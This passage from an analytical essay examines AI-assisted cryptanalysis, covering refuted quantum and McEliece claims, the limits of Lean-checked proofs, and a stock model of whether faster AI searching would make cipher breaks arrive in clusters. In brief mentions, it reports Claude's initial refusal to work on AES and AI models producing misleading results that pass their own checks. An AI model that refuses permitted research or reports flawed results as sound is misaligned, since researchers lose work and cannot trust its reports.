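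A gap in a proof doesn't show that an algorithm fails, because somebody might find a better proof. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had ruled that out by 15 August. They observed that after an early step, Simon's algorithm uses only about the top third of the binary digits of each qubit's label, and they proved that this is too little information to find the last digit of the secret number s.

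The earlier example with N = 16 shows why the low digits matter. There, an extra half turn on a qubit labelled 8 meant that s was odd. But a qubit labelled 9 with s = 8 has an angle of 4.5 turns, which also includes an extra half turn even though s is even. Someone who knows only the first two of the label's four binary digits can't tell 8 from 9, so they can't tell whether s is odd.

Their theorem implies that the algorithm either gives wrong answers or takes at least about 2^(n/9) steps, where n is the length of s. Simon added a response to his paper on 7 October and posted a revision the next day. As of 11 October, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry had not withdrawn their result, so the algorithm as first published should count as refuted.

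### An open claim about McEliece

In 2026 Ghoshal, Ishai, Jain and Sun described a quasi-polynomial distinguisher for McEliece-type codes. A distinguisher tells a real public key from a random code of the same size. It would show that the key has hidden structure, but would not by itself let anyone read a message. The security proofs for Classic McEliece don't assume that real keys look random.

The four researchers also sketched a way to decrypt messages, which would be far more serious. But they could not run a complete test on binary Goppa codes, the type that Classic McEliece uses, and they left proving or refuting the method as an open problem. In his August talk, Saarinen called the claim that it breaks Classic McEliece a conjecture. He had found no convincing evidence for it and no clear refutation, and he knew of no comment from Classic McEliece's designers.

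### What a Lean proof establishes

AI systems had to write their proofs for *FrontierMath Erdős* in Lean, a language with a small core program that checks every step against fixed logical rules. If the core accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from its assumptions. Readers then don't need to check the proof themselves, but they still have to decide whether the Lean theorem means the same as the one in the paper.

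A small difference in wording can change everything. Compare two ways to express that an attack runs in polynomial time:

- There is a polynomial p such that, for every n, the attack takes at most p(n) steps.
- For every n, there is a polynomial p such that the attack takes at most p(n) steps.

The first is what cryptographers mean. The second allows a different polynomial for each n, so it is true of any program that eventually stops, even one that takes 2^n steps. Lean would accept a correct proof of either.

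The definitions need checking too. Saarinen showed his audience an OpenAI theorem about a lattice problem. The theorem's Lean statement takes only a few lines, but those lines use terms that OpenAI defined elsewhere, and a mistake in one of the definitions would change the theorem's meaning.

Lean also doesn't test whether an assumption is true. If Nelson and colleagues had entered Heuristic 4 as an assumption, Lean could have accepted a proof that their attack was fast. The machine-checked part of Saarinen's refutation has a similar limit, because it also starts from explicit assumptions.

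For the November papers, Martin reports that Lean has confirmed that the proofs follow from the formal statements. But Anthropic says that only AI models have compared those statements with the papers. Relying on AI alone for this comparison is worrying, because a model that misunderstands a definition when it writes the Lean statement could misunderstand it again when it compares the statement with the paper. In the Gemini study of Erdős problems, Aletheia often solved the wrong problem because it had misread a technical term.

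Still, the Lean proofs let human experts concentrate on the main statements and definitions instead of checking every line of four papers.

### Do AI systems ease the bottleneck?

So far, AI systems have not made refutations of prominent claims much faster. In 2024, it took nine days to find the error in Chen's algorithm. The three refutations in 2026 took between five and about nine days, although AI tools helped with at least two of them. All these claims threatened important systems and immediately attracted leading experts. Apon worked on three of them, which suggests that few people can do this kind of checking.

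AI tools have made more difference to how people check claimed attacks. Nelson and colleagues had not implemented their own attack, and Saarinen modelled much of it in two days. When he tried to formalise Simon's work in Lean, he succeeded with the algorithm but not the proof, and Lemmas 3 and 4 looked wrong. Kirshanova reported that a separate AI-assisted analysis had also found a possible bug in Lemma 4.

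AI tools are better suited to refuting claims than to confirming them. One error is enough to invalidate a proof, and if a model reports one on a particular page, an expert can go straight there. To accept a proof, an expert has to be satisfied with every step, and a model that finds no error may have missed one.

The same tools also produce more claims to check. In Green's experience, models are "much better at producing results that look real but are misleading" than at producing real ones. In the Gemini study, most of the answers that passed Aletheia's own checks were wrong. Anthropic's researchers spent most of their time for several months verifying Claude's cryptographic results, and they expect human checking to become a bottleneck for the whole field.

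There is little sign yet that AI systems are generating large numbers of false breaks. People put forward all five of the failed or open claims described here, and none of the accounts credits an AI system with the central idea. But wrong results that researchers discard privately leave no public record, so checking false breaks may take more work than the published claims suggest.

AI systems probably ease the bottleneck for attacks that someone can run, since they can write the test program as well as find the attack. They are likely to worsen it for attacks that exist only on paper, at least while models can produce proofs faster than people can check them. Saarinen predicts that conferences that already ask for working code will also require machine-checkable proofs when a proof is a paper's main contribution. That requirement would help with results like the November ones, but less with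 the AES attack, where the main doubt is how much computation each step takes.

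## Would faster searching make breaks arrive in clusters?

If many connections are still unmade and AI systems suddenly make the search faster, many breaks could arrive within a few years of each other. That would be harder to cope with than the same number spread over decades, because the replacement for a broken system might itself be broken before people had finished installing it. Nobody knows how many connections remain, but simple arithmetic is enough to work out what the size and length of a cluster would depend on.

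### A stock that fills and drains

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are round guesses. Let S be the number of unmade connections that would each break some system. New papers and new systems add λ connections a year. Attackers find connections at a rate of h times the stock, so

dS/dt = λ − hS.

The stock stops changing when hS = λ, so it settles at S = λ/h. With λ = 2 and h = 0.05, it settles at 40. Attackers then find two connections a year, the same number that arrive, and each connection goes unfound for 1/h = 20 years on average.

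Now suppose that AI systems make the search k times faster overnight. The stock is still λ/h at that moment, so finds jump from λ to kλ a year. As the stock shrinks towards its new level of λ/(kh), finds fall back to λ. In the long run there are as many breaks a year as before, but each one has waited a shorter time. The total number of extra finds is the difference between the old stock and the new one:

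λ/h − λ/(kh) = (λ/h)(1 − 1/k).

With k = 10, finds jump from 2 to 20 a year, the stock falls from 40 to 4, and there are 36 extra finds in all. After t years the rate is 2 + 18e^(−t/2), which gives these totals:

| Year after the jump | Finds in the year | Stock at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 25.8 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.2 |

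The public might not see this peak. If experts can check only 6 claimed attacks a year, they will confirm 6 breaks in the first year instead of 16. The queue of unchecked attacks will grow for three years, to about 16. Two of the six checks each year go to the ordinary flow of attacks, which leaves four for the 36 extra finds, so the queue takes about nine years to clear. If half of all claims are false and each takes as long to check as a true one, clearing the queue takes 36 years, and if two-thirds are false, it never clears.

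### What changes the size of the cluster

The guess of 20 years for the average wait is probably too high. The fourteen dated breaks had waited between about three and a half and eight years on average, depending on what counts as an ingredient. In the model, the stock equals the arrivals per year times the average wait, so two arrivals a year would give a stock of between 7 and 16. Finds would still jump to 20 a year when the search became ten times faster, but the burst would add only 6 to 14 finds and end much sooner. The true average could be higher, because the list leaves out connections that are still waiting, or lower, because a list of famous breaks probably favours long waits.

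AI systems may also raise λ, because they help people publish new mathematics and design new systems. If λ triples while h rises tenfold, finds jump to 20 a year and then settle at 6 instead of 2. If both rise tenfold, finds go to 20 a year and stay there, so breaks would be far more common but wouldn't form a cluster.

A gradual improvement spreads the burst out. If h rises tenfold over five years, by the same percentage each year, the rate of finds climbs to about 10 a year by the end of the fifth year and never reaches 20. The total excess is still 36.

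In practice, progress comes partly in steps, because a new model can search many targets as soon as it is trained. Anthropic's researchers went from HAWK and AES to at least five other ciphers and hash functions within months. Suppose the tenfold improvement comes as two models, each about 3.2 times better than the last, with enough time between them for the stock to settle. Each release raises finds from 2 a year to about 6, but the first produces 27 extra finds and the second only 9.

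The model also treats every connection as equally hard to find, which is certainly wrong. Suppose one easy connection and one hard connection arrive each year, and that easy ones take two years to find on average and hard ones take forty. The stock then contains 2 easy connections and 40 hard ones. If AI systems speed up only the easy finds tenfold, there are fewer than 2 extra breaks in total. If they speed up only the hard finds tenfold, there are 36. A large cluster therefore requires AI systems to find connections that experts have missed for decades, not just ones that experts would soon have noticed.

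The Erdős problems show a similar mixture. AI tools helped clear many of the neglected ones within months, but people kept adding new problems to the list, and the number still open fell only from 700 in December 2025 to 652 in August 2026.

Finally, a single technique can break several systems. The attack on SIDH also broke B-SIDH and Séta, and LLL led to several knapsack attacks in about two years. But a shared technique doesn't always produce a cluster. Three attacks that used the differential of a public key were spread over seventeen years. The first was on a variant of Matsumoto–Imai in 2005. In 2007, Dubois, Fouque, Shamir and Stern forged signatures in SFLASH, which a European project had recommended in 2003. Beullens's attack on Rainbow followed in 2022.

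### Has AI already used up the old material?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument about AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He describes the growth of a machine's intelligence as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance,

where optimization power is the effort going into improving the machine and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises the chapter, recalcitrance might be very low for an AI system's "content", because people have already written so much for it to learn from. A machine as intelligent as a person could read the whole internet quickly and become much more capable. This is known as a content overhang.

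One objection in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* is that such a machine would already have read most of the internet while becoming that intelligent, so it would be surprising if such easy gains were "still sitting untouched". Another point raised there is that an overhang is a one-off event. Someone replied that a system might suddenly become able to use material that it couldn't use before, but conceded that the sudden change would then need an explanation. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* similarly argues that absorbing data quickly matters only if the design of AI systems itself improves rapidly.

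The objection is convincing about reading but less so about connecting. Language models learned from large amounts of published mathematics well before they could attack a serious cipher, so the papers had already been read, but most of the connections had not been made. By Anthropic's account, models went in a single year from failing against even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. If this is accurate, it is the kind of sudden change on which the reply depends. The gain is also one-off in the stock model, because however large k becomes, the extra finds can't exceed the original stock.

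Anthropic also suggests that some of the stock may be in the many ciphers in use that have had less scrutiny than they deserve. It says these may have "important weaknesses lying dormant" that language models will soon be able to find. In the model's terms, h is close to zero for a cipher that nobody studies, so its flaws can go unfound almost indefinitely. Anthropic's prediction is plausible, but the company sells language models and gave no estimate of how many weaknesses there are. Finding many of them may also take only a careful reading of the design, without any neglected theorem.

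### Combinations and the cost of trying them

Economists have studied the same problem more generally. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant growth*, treats new ideas as combinations of old ones and compares research to an agricultural station that breeds better plants by crossing existing varieties. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. A hundred results can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and adding one more result creates 100 new pairs. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited more by our ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones than by our ability to generate them.

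The economist Charles Jones merges Weitzman's approach with a 1997 model by Samuel Kortum, in which research is a series of random draws. Each combination is a recipe whose value comes from a probability distribution, and there are so many recipes that people will never run out. Progress may still be uneven. If values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the best of 1,000 recipes has an average value of about 7.5 and the best of a million about 14.4, so trying a thousand times as many recipes only roughly doubles the best value.

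An AI system could help by choosing which recipes to try first. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl model discovery as a search through a vast space of combinations, where each test takes substantial resources and a predictive model ranks the candidates. They express the ranking as a hazard function, the chance that the next test succeeds if all earlier ones have failed.

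Suppose there are 1,000 possible connections between a system and the older literature, exactly one leads to an attack, and an expert needs a month to test each. Searching in random order takes about 500 months on average, or 42 years. If a model reliably ranks the right connection in the top 50, the average falls to about 25 months. h rises twentyfold, although each test still takes a month.

But a poor ranking can be worse than a random order. Before 2022, a model trained on what isogeny researchers considered promising would probably have ranked abelian surfaces low, because the researchers saw no reason to try them. Claude's initial refusal to work on AES shows the same problem.

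Better ranking may not reduce testing, either. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl find in *Superhuman science* that AI predictions can raise or lower the demand for tests later in the process, depending on the type of innovation. In cryptanalysis, each find would need fewer tests, but many more searches would be worth starting, so demand for experts to check the results could rise even if the ranking were excellent.

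The main evidence against a large burst is that good ideas seem to be getting harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom (not Thomas Bloom of the Erdős website), Jones and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that research productivity was falling sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. For example, doubling the density of computer chips in the usual time now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

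If cryptanalysis works like this, ten times as much searching may produce far fewer than ten times as many finds. If finds rise only with the square root of effort, then tenfold effort in the earlier example would raise them from 2 to about 6 a year instead of 20, with 27 extra finds in all.

The comparison with chip design may not carry over. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. Doubling a chip's density today adds far more transistors than it did in 1970, so perhaps it should take more people. Nobody expects the number of broken systems to double every few years, so breaks could keep arriving at a steady rate even if chip design became much harder. The general point still holds, though, because attackers usually find the easiest connections early and leave the harder ones.

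### Clusters that happen by chance

Some years would have many more breaks than others even if nothing about the search changed. If breaks arrive independently at an average of two a year, the chance of exactly n in a given year is e^(−2)·2^n/n!, the Poisson distribution. The chance of five or more in a given year is 5.3 percent, but over forty years the chance of at least one such year is 1 − 0.947^40, or about 88.5 percent, and the chance of at least two is 63 percent. Picking out the busiest year in four decades therefore reveals very little about its cause.

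The busiest of forty years would need at least eight breaks to be surprising, since chance alone produces a year like that in only about 4 percent of forty-year periods. The burst in the basic example would almost certainly reach that threshold, because with 16 expected finds, the chance of at least eight is 99 percent. If checking limits confirmed breaks to six a year, no single year would reach it, but three years in a row at that limit would total 18 breaks, compared with an expected 6. Chance would produce such a total in fewer than one in ten thousand three-year periods.

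The calculation also assumes that breaks are independent. If techniques arrive at random and each breaks three systems, with the average still two breaks a year, the chance of five or more breaks in a year rises from 5 percent to 14 percent.

Two notable breaks happened in 2022, Rainbow and SIDH, which matches the assumed average of two a year. Counting B-SIDH and Séta as separate breaks makes four. At that average, four or more breaks would occur by chance in about one year in seven, so neither count suggests anything unusual.

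There were many more announcements in 2026, but most don't count as breaks. The attacks on HAWK, SpoC and KINDI do, although SpoC and KINDI were abandoned candidates by then. The attacks on AES, LEA and Serpent work only on reduced versions. The November result does not break lattice-based cryptography, as Ryan stresses, and the claims by Luo and Simon failed. That leaves three breaks, or a few more if we include attacks on unusual uses or parameters. About a third of years would have three or more by chance. The 60 hours Mythos needed for the HAWK attack is better evidence of faster searching than the number of breaks that year.

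### A burst without AI

The average of two a year is a guess, and it is far too low if every proposed system counts. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, examined all 69 submissions that NIST posted in 2017 for its post-quantum competition. Using the full list reduced the risk of choosing cases because they gave an interesting answer. He counted a submission as broken if its smallest proposed version was known to be easier to break than AES-128.

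Cryptanalysts broke 20 of the 69 submissions during the competition's first round, which lasted just over a year. In a post about the paper that November, Bernstein (2023) reported that 48 percent had been broken, including 25 percent of those that survived the first round. Cryptanalysts had therefore broken the survivors at a rate of only about 6 percent a year since January 2019. If they had kept up their first-round pace, they would have broken about 85 percent of the submissions by then.

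Bernstein also describes an earlier estimate, based on 15 submissions to the AES competition, that about a third of new systems are publicly broken within twelve months. The figure for NIST's post-quantum submissions is close, at 29 percent in slightly more than a year.

This burst looks much like the one in the stock model, but AI systems had nothing to do with it. NIST's deadline exposed 69 little-tested systems to attackers at the same time, and the weakest were broken early. A batch of new systems and a sudden improvement in searching both produce many breaks followed by a decline. Anyone who sees a cluster in the late 2020s should therefore check how many new systems had recently appeared.

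Bernstein's criticism of another published model also applies here. In that model every system is breakable, and the chance that someone has found the break approaches 100 percent exponentially, at a different rate for each system. No result can refute the model, because a broken system counts as confirmation and attackers may just need more time to break the others. The stock model has the same weakness if one can choose a new h for every connection after seeing the result.

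This is easier to test if one also looks at the wait, meaning how long each break had been possible before anyone found it. In the basic example, 78 percent of the undiscovered breaks have already been possible for more than five years when the search speeds up, so most of the early finds should be that old. Even if the average wait is only three and a half years, about 24 percent of the early finds should be that old. If many new targets had appeared at once instead, the breaks would have very short waits.

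On this test, the cases from 2026 fall into two groups. The HAWK attack had been possible for one to three years, and HOVER used a method published the same year. People were already working on these targets, and the attacks used recent results soon after they appeared. The flaws in SpoC and KINDI had been public for about seven and nine years, but few people had reason to study abandoned designs, and neither attack needed an old theorem. That fits Anthropic's remark about neglected ciphers. Unlike the attack on SIKE, none of the 2026 breaks used decades-old mathematics against a closely studied system. There are too few cases to rule out that many such connections remain to be found, but nobody has yet shown that AI systems are finding them in large numbers.

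### Searching before deployment

Designers can use the same systems as attackers, and a break does much less harm if it comes before anyone relies on the target. Anthropic expects AI review of specifications to become a powerful tool in developing new standards. Anne Neuberger, a former White House deputy national security adviser, said that if the results in the November papers hold up, people should use AI in designing future standards, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

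About seven years passed between the submission of ML-KEM's original design in 2017 and NIST's final standard in 2024. In the stock model, a connection that exists at the start of such a period has a 30 percent chance of being found by the end if h = 0.05, and a 97 percent chance if h = 0.5. Faster searching would therefore make most of these breaks happen before deployment, as long as people publish what they find.

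But designers can only find connections whose ingredients already exist. In six of the fourteen dated breaks, everything the attack needed was in print when the target appeared:

- RSA with short private exponents;
- the basic knapsack system, using continued fractions;
- Matsumoto–Imai;
- high-degree hyperelliptic curves;
- trace-one curves;
- SIKE.

MD5 would be a seventh if the new way of adjusting messages counts as part of the connection. For Rainbow and the strong Diffie–Hellman problem, the older result and the target date from the same year. The other five attacks needed something that came later, so even a perfect search on the day the target was published would have missed them. It would also have missed the attack on HAWK, a 2022 scheme that was broken using results from 2023 to 2025.

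Designers would therefore have to repeat the search whenever a relevant paper or a better model appeared. That may be affordable. Anthropic spent roughly $100,000 on HAWK, and at that price one search for each of NIST's 69 submissions would have cost about $6.9 million, although unsuccessful searches might cost more than the successful one on HAWK.

A system that survives such a search may still be weak. Bernstein points out that any process that discards publicly broken systems will seem to have a perfect record at the moment of selection, and that later attacks take time to reveal its mistakes. By November 2023, attackers had broken 36 percent of the submissions NIST picked for its second round, compared with 25 percent of all submissions that were unbroken when it chose. The picked systems may have fared worse because attackers concentrated on them.

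Private searching would also make clusters harder to see. A designer who finds a flaw before publishing can quietly abandon the system, so the break never enters the public record. The number of published breaks could then fall even while AI systems were finding more breaks.

Systems already in use are a harder problem, because replacing them takes years. According to MeriTalk, US agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, with most of the rest following by 2035. In the stock model, a connection still undiscovered at the end of 2026 has an 18 percent chance of being found by the end of 2030 if h = 0.05, and an 86 percent chance if h = 0.5. With the faster search, agencies would have a good chance of learning about a flaw before they finished moving, although many would already have installed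 the flawed system.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the expert review group's statement on the November result, recommends designing systems so that people can replace a single scheme quickly.

Clusters of breaks would make hybrids, the combinations of different schemes that the group also recommends, less safe than they seem. If two schemes each have a 10 percent chance of being broken within a decade, and the breaks are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 percent. But if AI searching is equally likely to be very effective or ineffective, each scheme might have a 19 percent chance of being broken in the first case and a 1 percent chance in the second. Each scheme's overall chance would still be 10 percent, but the chance of losing both would rise to 1.8 percent. A hybrid would still be much safer than a single scheme.
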